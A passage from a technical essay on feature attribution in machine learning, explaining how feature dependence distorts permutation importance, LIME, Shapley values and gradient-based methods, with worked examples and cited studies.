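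The first term is the feature's importance in the true relationship, and Borgonovo and colleagues show that it equals the whole score for a perfect predictor. The bracket is the model's squared error on shuffled rows minus its squared error on real ones. Shuffling the irrelevant $x_2$ doesn't change $g$, so the first and last terms are zero and its entire score is the model's extra error in places without data.

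The last term can be negative, so extrapolation can lower a score as well as inflate it. In the forest above, the trees that extrapolate in the wrong direction keep the prediction close to its old value when $x_1$ is shuffled. If the forest behaves like $0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2$ away from the band, $x_1$ gets only 56% of its correct importance, and $x_2$, which should get none, gets 6% of $x_1$'s correct importance.

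This leakage can't explain why both scores rise when two correlated features have real and equal effects. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou add that such a pair produces a stronger joint signal than two independent features would, so trees split on it more often. In their simulations, forests and networks ranked the pair above independent features with the same coefficients.

Whether any of this is an error depends on what the score is meant to describe. The forest returns 0.3 at (0.1, 0.9), so a nonzero score for $x_2$ correctly describes how that forest responds. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou explicitly set aside the audit of a fixed model and treat the score as an estimate of what the same calculation would give for the true relationship. By that standard, the score is skewed. An auditor could accept it, but should know that much of it comes from inputs that, as Molnar and colleagues note, the model will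 probably never receive in use.

### LIME's neighbourhood

An earlier version of the same paper, Hooker and Mentch (2019), *Please Stop Permuting Features*, exempted LIME from this criticism because LIME is used to study the model close to one input. That describes the idea fairly, but LIME's default software for tabular data works differently.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how Tabular LIME generates its samples. It first divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of training rows. For each feature in a sample, it then picks a bin at random and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. Because it treats each feature separately, the samples don't reproduce any correlation in the data. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, 12.5% of samples (2 of the 16 bin combinations) still put one feature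 in its lowest quarter and the other in its highest, compared with about one in 7,500 real rows.

The closeness weights can give such samples more weight than realistic ones. A sample's weight is $\exp(-m/2\nu^2)$, where $m$ is the number of features that fall outside the explained row's bins and $\nu$ is a setting. Suppose the explained row is in the top bin on both correlated features. A sample that is low on the first and high on the second has $m = 1$. A sample that is low on both is far more realistic, but it has $m = 2$ and so gets less weight.

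For text and images, LIME deletes words or patches instead. *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) criticises the standard sampling for ignoring correlation between features and proposes building the samples from a graph of the image's patches.

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's samples resemble real neighbours. For each of 717 newsgroup posts, they used a statistical test to check whether LIME's perturbed versions and the most similar training posts came from the same distribution. With 20 or more samples, the test rejected this hypothesis for every post. The model's outputs on the two sets also differed, for 72% of posts with 20 samples and for all posts with 200. For photographs, the test rejected the hypothesis for all 188 images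 they report.

These rejections are weaker evidence than they sound. A hundred shortened versions of one post would differ from a hundred other posts even if each shortened version read naturally, and with enough samples such a test detects even small differences. The study therefore shows that LIME queries the model on a different population of inputs, but not how many of them are impossible or how wrong the scores are.

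### Shapley estimates

A Shapley calculation considers every set $S$ of known features. Marginal sampling mixes known and random values for every set except the empty set and the full set, which with ten features means 1,022 of 1,024 sets. A mixture does harm only if it separates dependent features, keeping the known values of some and drawing random values for others.

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, perturbation methods that add features one at a time constantly rely on impossible inputs. Suppose the missing values in each draw come together from one real row. Then every contribution averaged into the score of $x_1$ compares a matched pair of values with a mismatched one. If $x_2$ comes before $x_1$ in the order, the mismatch occurs just before $x_1$ is added, when $x_2$ has its true value and $x_1$ a random one. If $x_2$ comes later, the mismatch occurs just after $x_1$ is added,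 when $x_1$ has its true value and $x_2$ a random one. An unrelated third feature is also affected, because in a third of all orders it is added between the two, while they are mismatched.

Impossible inputs can cause problems even when a function's outputs are correct everywhere. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features*, use such a function, $f = e^{x_1 + x_2}$. The first feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second is uniform between 0 and $1 - x_1$, like two shares of one budget. Their sum never exceeds 1, so the output for a possible input never exceeds 2.72. For each value of $x_1$, they plot the average output with $x_2$ drawn from its overall distribution. This average is $v(\{1\})$ under marginal sampling, and above about $x_1 = 0.75$ it is higher than any prediction in their data.

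For the row (0.9, 0.05), the model predicts 2.59. When $x_1$ is 0.9, $x_2$ can be at most 0.1, but 67% of the values supplied by marginal sampling are larger. These impossible values raise $v(\{1\})$ to 3.24, so adding $x_2$ second lowers the output by 0.66, and $x_2$'s Shapley value is −0.51. Yet 0.05 is the midpoint of the range open to $x_2$ in that row, so someone who already knew $x_1$ would learn next to nothing from it. The negative score makes sense as a comparison with the average $x_2$ across all rows, which is 0.25, but $x_2$ cannot be that large when $x_1$ is 0.9.

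### Features that can stand in for each other

Redundancy can produce the opposite error. Leave-one-out gave both smoke detectors a score of zero because either one was enough without the other. In trained classifiers, scores shrink toward zero gradually as redundant evidence accumulates, because the output flattens.

Suppose a classifier judges film reviews by counting words such as "terrible", "awful" and "dreadful". If a review contains $m$ of these words, the classifier gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{4 - 6m})$ that it is negative. That probability is 0.02 with none of the words, 0.88 with one, and more than 0.999 with two or three.

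| Damning words in the review | Leave-one-out score of each | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

Each damning word added to the review makes it more clearly negative but lowers the score of every damning word. With three such words, a reader of the scores would conclude that the classifier ignores all of them. As in the alarm example, the scores correctly measure only the effect of deleting one word at a time.

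Permutation importance has a similar weakness when a model spreads its reliance over near-copies. If ten columns contain almost the same standardised measurement and the model averages them, each has weight 0.1. Shuffling one column raises the squared error by $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$, while shuffling all ten with the same permutation raises it by 2. The ten separate scores therefore sum to a tenth of the joint score, and discarding every column that scores below 0.05 would remove the measurement entirely.

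Retraining also lets one feature substitute for another. Let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, with both features standard normal. If they are independent, dropping $x_1$ and training a new model raises the expected squared error by 1. At correlation 0.9 the error rises by only 0.19, the part of the variance of $x_1$ that can't be predicted from $x_2$, because the new model gives $x_2$ a larger weight. Hooker and Mentch derive this result for linear models in general. The LOCO score is 81% lower than in the independent case, although $x_1$ has the same coefficient in the true relationship.

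When two features in a flexible model are correlated, mismatched rows can inflate their importance scores while each feature's ability to replace the other lowers them. A reader therefore can't tell from a high correlation alone whether the reported importance is too large or too small.

### When neither error matters

Both errors disappear for an additive linear model that is correct everywhere, if the goal is to measure the function's response to one feature at a time. Shuffling $x_1$ changes the output by $\beta_1(\tilde x_1 - x_1)$, where $\beta_1$ is the coefficient, whatever value $x_2$ has, so the change is the same whether or not the resulting row is possible. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance is $2\beta_j^2$ times the feature's variance, however correlated the features are. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise show that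 LIME's scores for a linear function are proportional to the coefficients, and that features the function doesn't use get zero apart from sampling noise.

The model need not be linear. If it is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the change in its prediction depends only on the shuffled feature, and shuffling keeps that feature within its own range. The condition that the model be correct everywhere is harder to meet, and even a linear regression can fail it when two features are nearly identical.

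Even in the ideal case, single-feature scores don't give the importance of a group. If two standard normal features with correlation 0.9 both have coefficient 1, each has a permutation importance of 2. Shuffling the two columns together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row, gives a joint importance of 7.6, not the sum of 4, because the features usually push the output in the same direction. Hooker and Mentch point out that none of the single-feature measures they discuss can recover this joint importance, and they recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining the model.

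## Why gradient methods do not escape the problem

Dependence between features causes a problem for gradients similar to the impossible rows that distort permutation importance. A gradient describes the function at the real input, without shuffled columns or substitute values, but each partial derivative is the effect of moving one feature while the rest stay fixed. When features are dependent, even a tiny move of that kind leads away from the data.

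### Slopes along the data and away from them

In the duplicated-temperature data, $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, so real rows differ from one another only along the direction (1, 1). The gradient of $f_k$ splits into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$(1+k,\,-k) = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right) + \left(k + \tfrac12\right)(1, -1).$$

The part along the data is (0.5, 0.5) for every $k$, but the other part changes with $k$. At $k = 10$ it is (10.5, −10.5), 21 times as long as the part along the data.

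The full gradient (11, −10) is correct for any change that could occur in the data. If both columns rise by 0.1, it predicts a change of $1.1 - 1.0 = 0.1$, which matches the actual change. Reading the two entries separately is misleading because each includes a slope that the training data did not constrain.

Projecting the gradient onto the direction (1, 1) removes the component that points away from the data and leaves (0.5, 0.5), the same scores that conditional sampling gives at the point (1, 1). This correction is right if the score should reflect the information in the columns, but the engineer with a failing sensor still needs the original gradient, (11, −10).

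Training can shrink the off-data part. Weight decay, a common training setting, multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Minimizing the loss restores the on-data part, because the predictions depend on it, but not the off-data part. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for small networks whose training data lie exactly in a linear subspace. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, training for $T$ steps multiplies the parts of the first-layer weights that point outside the subspace by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, they shrink by 39% after 10,000 steps and 99% after 100,000.

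Near-copies are a harder case because the data vary slightly in the off-data direction, so the loss affects the model's weight there. In a linear model with a penalty $\lambda$ on squared weights, a direction in which the data have variance $v$ keeps a share $v/(v+\lambda)$ of its unpenalised weight. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that share is 95% for $v = 2$ and 9% for $v = 0.01$. The penalty shrinks the weight in the low-variance direction whether that direction contains measurement noise or a real signal, such as a small temperature difference across a wall that shows how fast heat is escaping.

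### What a classifier's gradient contains

Classifiers have another source of arbitrary slopes. A typical network computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits $f_i$ into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g$ to every logit's gradient. For example, adding 100 times the brightness of one corner pixel to both logits of a cat-versus-dog classifier changes none of its predictions, but makes that pixel seem extremely important in the gradient of either logit.

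Projection doesn't solve this, because $g$ can also vary along the data. Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits does solve it, because $g$ cancels. Even then, similar predictions don't guarantee similar gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss, which changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but its slope by up to $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the slope can change by 10. These constructions show that such effects are possible, but they don't show that ordinary training produces them.

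In practice, image gradients often do outline the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier is also an accidental model of what its images look like. If one treats $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density for images of class $i$, and the classes are equally common, then

$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i).$$

On this reading, a logit's gradient shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of its class, according to the network.

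They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network with an extra term that moved its implied density closer to the real one, and another with a term that moved it further away. The test replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The network with the better density kept more accuracy than the ordinary one, and the network with the worse density kept the least. Gradients from the improved network also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did. However, the improved network's accuracy on unaltered images was 72.2%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary one. A simple penalty on the size of the gradient brought similar benefits, with accuracy at 76.6%.

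If this account is right, a logit's gradient also reflects the dependence between features. Suppose that, within a class, two features are standard normal with correlation 0.9. At the point (1, 0.5), the gradient of the log density is (−2.89, 2.11). The signs are opposite because, with this correlation, bringing the two values closer together makes the row more typical. They don't show how either feature separates this class from the others.

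In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a real network's gradient lies along the data. They trained an image generator to produce handwritten digits of 32 by 32 pixels from 10 adjustable numbers. Each image can therefore change slightly in only 10 independent directions, out of 1,024, and still be one the generator could produce. They divided the length of the gradient's projection onto those directions by the gradient's full length.

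| Gradient | Fraction along the data |
|---|---|
| Random direction | about 0.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.31 |
| Ordinary network, input times gradient | 0.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.68 |

Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause errors. On the same measure, the duplicated function with $k = 10$ scores 0.05. The ordinary network's 0.31 is well above chance, but the off-data part still has about 95% of the gradient's length, because the squared lengths of perpendicular parts add up to the squared length of the whole.

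Better accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Bordt and colleagues found that the fraction of the gradient lying along the data rose quickly at the start of training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. They also prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients that lie along the data for about half of its inputs and at right angles to the data for the other half.

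Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare the two parts of an attribution. In 580 of 600 comparisons, people called the on-data part more structured, and they never chose the off-data part. This doesn't show that the on-data part is a correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that a random direction along the data also looks structured, and they treat alignment only as a necessary condition. They also hold that the off-data part explains nothing, even if the model responds to it strongly. That makes sense for a score about real images, but the off-data part would be the most useful to someone who wants to fool the classifier with tiny changes.

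### Saturation and the values of other features

Saturation, the flattening that shrank the film-review classifier's leave-one-out scores, also shrinks its gradients. If $p$ is the probability of a negative review and the word count is treated as continuous, the slope for each damning word is $6p(1-p)$. This slope falls from 0.63 with one such word in the review to 0.002 with two, so a word's gradient depends on the other words in the review.

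Here, the interaction comes from the output scale, since the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 6m - 4$ for $m$ damning words, have a constant slope of 6. When the output is a product of features that can be positive or negative, no rescaling of the output removes the interaction, because the sign of one feature determines whether raising the other increases or decreases the output.

Dependence can make an interaction look like a curved effect of a single feature. For $f = x_1x_2$, the output is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. If both features are standard normal with correlation 0.9, rows with $x_1 = 2$ have an average $x_2$ of 1.8. Someone who plots the gradient against $x_1$ will see it rise by 0.9 per unit on average, just as it would if the function contained the term $0.45x_1^2$, and would wrongly conclude that $x_1$ has a curved effect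 of its own. With independent features, the average gradient would be zero at every value of $x_1$.

### Straight paths and their baselines

Integrated gradients avoid the saturation problem, but they use gradients at inputs other than the real one. Whether those inputs are plausible depends on how the data is distributed.

For normally distributed data, a straight path from the mean is fairly safe. The density at $x$ depends only on the squared distance

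$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. A point at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path has squared distance $\alpha^2D^2(x)$, so it has a higher density than the input itself. With correlation 0.9, the path to (2, 2) goes through (1, 1), whereas leave-one-out evaluates the implausible (0, 2). With many features, the middle of the path is still unusual in one respect. For 100 features, $D^2$ is typically 100, give or take 14, but halfway along the path it is only about 25. The values fit together as the correlations require, yet hardly any real row is so close to average in everything.

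The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure rather than a realistic photograph, and the average of thousands is a blur, so the integrated gradients path from the mean image to a photograph passes through hazy images of a faint object. A black baseline gives darkened copies of the photograph, which look more natural, but integrated gradients then assign zero to every black pixel because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a picture of black jets in which integrated gradients give the jets almost no importance.

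Attribution scores can depend on the model's behavior off the data even when every point on the path is plausible. In the temperature example, every point between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a possible row, but the off-data part still contributes 10.5 to the first integrated gradient and −10.5 to the second.

The baseline can also reverse a ranking. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) use a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). Yang and colleagues call this misleading because the same formula applies at both points, and in it $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. They propose baselines close to the input, which give a ratio of 3 to 1 at both points. That ratio describes how the function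 responds near the input. The original scores correctly account for the whole rise from zero, and at (1.5, 1.5) most of that rise took place where $x_2$ had more weight.

Expected gradients avoid relying on a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many baselines from the training data. A black pixel can then receive a nonzero score, since most baselines have another colour there. But Yang and colleagues find that the method often overstates the importance of the background. Each path between two photographs also passes through blends of the two that look like double exposures. For the product at (2, 1) with correlation 0.9, expected gradients are (0.55, 0.55), the same as the marginal Shapley values. For the duplicated temperatures, they are still (11, −10).

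Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, instead choose baselines at random points along the path from the original baseline to the input. They prove that this is equivalent to weighting gradients near the input more heavily. With evenly spread baselines, the variance due to random gradient noise falls to a third, so its standard deviation falls to 58%. But if the gradient is constant, the score falls to half, so the ratio of score to noise falls slightly. The scores also no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the original baseline.

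### Paths that bend

Other variants replace the straight line with a different route. This can't help with the duplicated temperatures, because the gradient is (11, −10) everywhere, so every route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives the same scores. The choice of route can matter when the gradient changes along the way.

Guided integrated gradients move the features with the smallest gradients first, to avoid steep and noisy regions. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared this path with the straight path on six image networks, using three tests that remove or restore pixels. The guided path did worse in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

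Their own method keeps the straight path and divides each change in output among the features using weights based on squared gradients. At the setting they found effective for image networks, it would give the duplicated function scores of about (0.999, 0.001). The cancellation disappears, but nearly all the credit goes to one of two identical columns. With $k = 0$, where the function doesn't use the second column, that column would still get a score of 0.42.

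As Salek and Enguehard describe it, manifold integrated gradients addresses off-data inputs by training an image generator and routing the path through images that the generator can produce, so the intermediate steps look realistic. The method also requires retraining the classifier on the generator's reconstructions, so the resulting scores describe a slightly different model.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the difference between image and baseline as a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to split it into layers, ordered by how much of the difference each accounts for. The path adds the large layers first, which usually hold broad shapes, and the fine texture later. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps, but they also state that their order is optimal for reconstructing the image and that this doesn't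 guarantee the scores are faithful to the model.

Geodesic integrated gradients choose the path according to the model. Salek and Enguehard start from a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Its output is almost flat except at the boundary, so points deep inside one crescent get nearly the same prediction, and they argue that such points should get similar scores. With straight paths this often fails, because some paths run along the steep boundary and collect large scores of opposite sign. Their method looks for the path $\gamma$ with the smallest length

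$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \dot\gamma(t)\big|\,dt,$$

which adds up every rise and fall of the output along the way.

They state a theorem that the absolute scores sum to $|f(x) - f(x')|$, meaning that no scores cancel, if and only if the path is the shortest in this sense. The duplicated function is a counterexample. Its straight path has length 1, the smallest possible for an output that rises from 0 to 1, but the absolute scores sum to 21. The length formula adds the features' contributions before taking the absolute value, so 11 and −10 count as a change of 1. Cancellation is also not always a fault. A loan model that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt should produce scores of opposite sign.

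The test results are modest. Salek and Enguehard checked whether the half of the points with the largest scores on the crescents belonged to the correct class, over a range of noise levels. A perfect method would get 0.60 on this test, and random scores would get 0.30. The geodesic method got 0.53, a method that hides one feature at a time got 0.52, and ordinary integrated gradients got 0.49.

They also tested 100 photographs by masking the top-ranked pixels. The average drop in the predicted probability was 0.27 for the geodesic method, 0.21 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.16 for random scores. On a second measure, based on log-odds, the geodesic method scored 1.44 and the next best method 1.28. They report no confidence intervals, and each image took about 14 minutes, compared with one second for the straight path. For images, the method only approximates the shortest path. That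 path can also pass through regions far from any real photograph, because the length formula only steers it away from steep regions.

### Reporting interactions separately

Integrated Hessians leave the path alone and report more than one number per feature. They apply integrated gradients twice, first to the model and then to each feature's score as a function of the input. For two different features $i$ and $j$, this gives

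$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

A similar formula gives each feature a score of its own, $\Gamma_{ii}$. Adding a feature's own score to its terms with all the others recovers its ordinary integrated gradient. For three of the four small functions, with a zero baseline, the results are:

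| Function | Input | Own score of $x_1$ | Own score of $x_2$ | Pair ($\Gamma_{12} + \Gamma_{21}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (1, 1) | 11 | −10 | 0 |
| Redundancy, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Product, $x_1x_2$ | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The zero in the first row shows that the large opposite scores don't come from an interaction. In the second row, the negative pair score shows that the two smoke detectors overlap. The pair scores don't fully separate interactions from individual effects, though. In the product, neither feature has any effect while the other is at zero, so one would expect the pair to receive the whole output of 2, but it receives only half.

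Second derivatives are also hard to use in practice because many networks are piecewise linear, which makes their second derivatives zero almost everywhere. One first has to replace the kinks between the linear pieces with smooth curves, as Srinivas and Fleuret did for their own second-derivative calculations.

### Where the plain gradient does better

A method can also fail when there is no dependence between features. For example, two models might each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A's output rises linearly from 0 to 1. Model B's output climbs to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls with slope −1, so it also reaches 1 at the input. Any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. A user can't tell from that score whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, but can tell from the gradient at the input,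 which is 1 for Model A and −1 for Model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalize this to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal sampling meet both conditions.

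The theorem assumes that the baseline sometimes puts the feature outside the small interval around its current value that the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that follow any chosen curve inside that interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

Now take any two descriptions of how the model behaves inside the interval, such as "rising" and "falling", and any rule for deciding between them from the score. Let specificity be the rule's chance of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity its chance of rejecting that description when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then

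$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule can beat guessing. The proof works like the example above. For any local behaviour and any score, one can change the model outside the interval so that it has that behaviour and that score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough interval, the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a model that barely responds to a feature from one that responds clearly. They don't claim that it works over larger intervals.

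The guarantee concerns the worst model in the class, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, kept the others fixed, and tested whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the change in the model's output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs and examining its outputs.

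None of this requires feature dependence, as the single-feature example shows. But dependence affects which attributions score well on the tests. When features are correlated, changing one while holding the rest fixed moves the input off the data, so the correct answer includes the slope that Bordt and colleagues would discard. For the duplicated temperatures, raising only the second reading lowers the output, but the projected gradient (0.5, 0.5) has the wrong sign for that reading.

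The theorem does not cover Shapley values with conditional sampling when features are dependent, because they aren't linear in this sense. For $f = x_1$ with two identical columns, they give half the credit to $x_2$, even though $f$ does not depend on it. But they are no better at the local task, because with a single feature they reduce to the prediction minus the average prediction, which does not show whether the function is rising or falling at the input.

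## Filling in missing features from the data's own distribution

When only one of the duplicated temperature readings is known, marginal sampling usually fills in a different value for the other. Conditional sampling draws it only from rows that agree with the known reading. Its value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \int f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\,dx_{\bar S}.$$

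The calculation of Shapley values for one row then has four steps:

1. Choose a set $S$ of features to treat as known, and keep the row's own values for them.
2. Draw values for the missing features from their distribution given the known ones.
3. Run the model on the completed row, repeat the draw many times, and average the outputs to estimate $v(S)$.
4. Do the same for other sets, and put the results into the Shapley formula.

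Only the second step differs from marginal sampling. A score labelled "SHAP" may come from either conditional or marginal sampling. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, define SHAP through conditional expectations, as Lundberg and Lee did. But Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, Kernel SHAP, assumes independent features and so samples marginally.

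For normally distributed features, the second step has an exact formula. Let $\mu$ be the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, each split into a known part $S$ and a missing part $\bar S$. Given the known values, the missing features are again normal, with

$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S \mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

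For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the conditional distribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$ has mean $\rho x_1$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$, about a third of marginal draws cross the three-standard-deviation limit, while conditional draws cross it as rarely as real rows do.

### The small functions again

The table compares the two kinds of sampling on the four small functions. Conditional leave-one-out is the prediction minus $v(S)$, where $S$ contains every feature except the one being scored. In the redundancy row, the two smoke detectors are independent, and each is equally likely to be on or off.

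| Function | Input | Marginal Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Conditional leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: $11x_1 - 10x_2$ | (1, 1) | (11, −10) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Redundancy: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | (0.125, 0.125) | (0.125, 0.125) | (0, 0) |
| Product: $x_1x_2$, correlation 0.9 | (2, 1) | (0.55, 0.55) | (1.9, −0.8) | (1.1, −1.6) |
| Suppressor: $0.78x_1 - 0.62x_2$ | (1, 1) | (0.78, −0.62) | (0.41, −0.25) | (0.16, −0.51) |

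For the duplicated temperatures, whichever column comes first raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each column comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5. The number $k$ has no effect, because the model only receives rows in which $x_1 = x_2$.

Conditional leave-one-out gives both columns a score of zero, since each can be filled in perfectly from the other. Deleting every feature that scores zero would remove the temperature altogether.

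In the product, the average output is 0.9. Someone who learns only that $x_1 = 2$ expects $x_2$ to be 1.8 and the output to be 3.6. Someone who learns only that $x_2 = 1$ expects $x_1$ to be 0.9, so the expected output stays at 0.9. The scores are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(3.6 - 0.9) + (2 - 0.9)\big] = 1.9, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.9 - 0.9) + (2 - 3.6)\big] = -0.8.$$

The second feature's score is negative because $x_2$ is lower than expected given $x_1 = 2$. The function still increases with $x_2$, so the score's sign doesn't show how the model responds to that feature.

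The suppressor has no effect when it comes first, because $v(\{2\}) = 0.78 \times 0.8x_2 - 0.62x_2 = 0$. When it comes second, it lowers the output. A reading of 1 in the first channel looks mostly like signal, so the expected disturbance in the second channel is only 0.19 and the expected output is 0.66. But the second channel actually reads 1, which means much of the first reading was noise, and the output falls to 0.16. The suppressor's score is half of that drop, −0.25, because it averages the effects from the two orders.

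Conditional sampling changes nothing for the smoke detectors, because realistic substitute values don't remove an interaction in the model.

The benefit of conditional sampling is clearest where marginal sampling produces impossible inputs. For $f = e^{x_1 + x_2}$, where $x_1 + x_2$ cannot exceed 1, conditional sampling draws only values that satisfy this limit. The score of $x_2$ at (0.9, 0.05) is then −0.01, compared with −0.51 under marginal sampling.

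### Drawing the missing values

These calculations used known distributions, but with real data one has to estimate the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) divides the estimators into those that generate missing values and those that predict the model's output directly.

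The Gaussian estimator takes the mean and covariance from the training data and applies the formula above. If the data aren't normally distributed, this introduces an error that more data won't remove. In the suppressor example, the first channel is a mixture of two bell curves, one for each outcome. The Gaussian formula gives an expected disturbance of 0.4 instead of 0.19, and scores of (0.34, −0.19) instead of (0.41, −0.25). If the known features include two exact copies of the same feature, $\Sigma_{SS}$ has no inverse, and the formula can't be applied until one copy is removed.

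A Gaussian copula allows each feature to have any distribution, but still assumes that the dependence between features is that of a joint normal distribution. It uses ranks to convert each feature to a normal scale, draws the missing values on that scale, and converts them back. Suppose $x_1$ is standard normal and $x_2 = x_1^2$. Their correlation is zero on both the original and the converted scale, so the Gaussian and copula estimators would treat the features as independent. Given $x_1 = 2$, both estimators would fill in values from the whole distribution of $x_2$ instead of 4.

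The empirical method of Aas and colleagues fills in missing features with values from similar training rows. It gives each row the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the row's distance from the explained row, measured on the known features only. A small $\sigma$ restricts the method to very similar rows, which leaves few usable ones and makes the estimate noisy. As $\sigma$ becomes very large, the method reduces to marginal sampling.

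Similar rows also become scarce as the number of known features grows. Among 10,000 rows of independent standard normal features, about 800 lie within 0.1 of zero on one given feature, about 5 on three, and probably none on five. Aas and colleagues therefore also combine methods, using similar rows when at most three features are known and the Gaussian or copula estimator otherwise.

Conditional inference trees offer another way to choose similar rows. The method grows a tree that predicts the missing features from the known ones, finds the leaf that contains the explained row, and draws missing values from the training rows in that leaf. It handles both categorical and numerical features and assumes no particular distribution, but it assumes that rows in a leaf are interchangeable and needs a new tree for each set $S$.

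A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to generate data from a small set of random numbers. Olsen and colleagues train one to reproduce features hidden from it, so the same network can fill in any set of missing features. It too handles mixed data without assuming a particular distribution, but the quality of its samples depends on how well it was trained.

When the model is steep off the data, small errors in these draws can give a score the wrong sign. The empirical method combines the explained row's known values with another row's values for the missing features, and the two may not quite match. For the duplicated temperatures at (1, 1), rows near $x_1 = 1$ lie slightly more often below 1 than above it, because the data are denser towards the mean. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and unlimited data, the average substitute for $x_2$ is 0.99 instead of 1. The function $11x_1 - 10x_2$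 multiplies this gap by ten, and the scores become (0.60, 0.40). With $\sigma = 0.3$ they are (1.37, −0.37), so the score for $x_2$ has the wrong sign.

### Predicting the output directly

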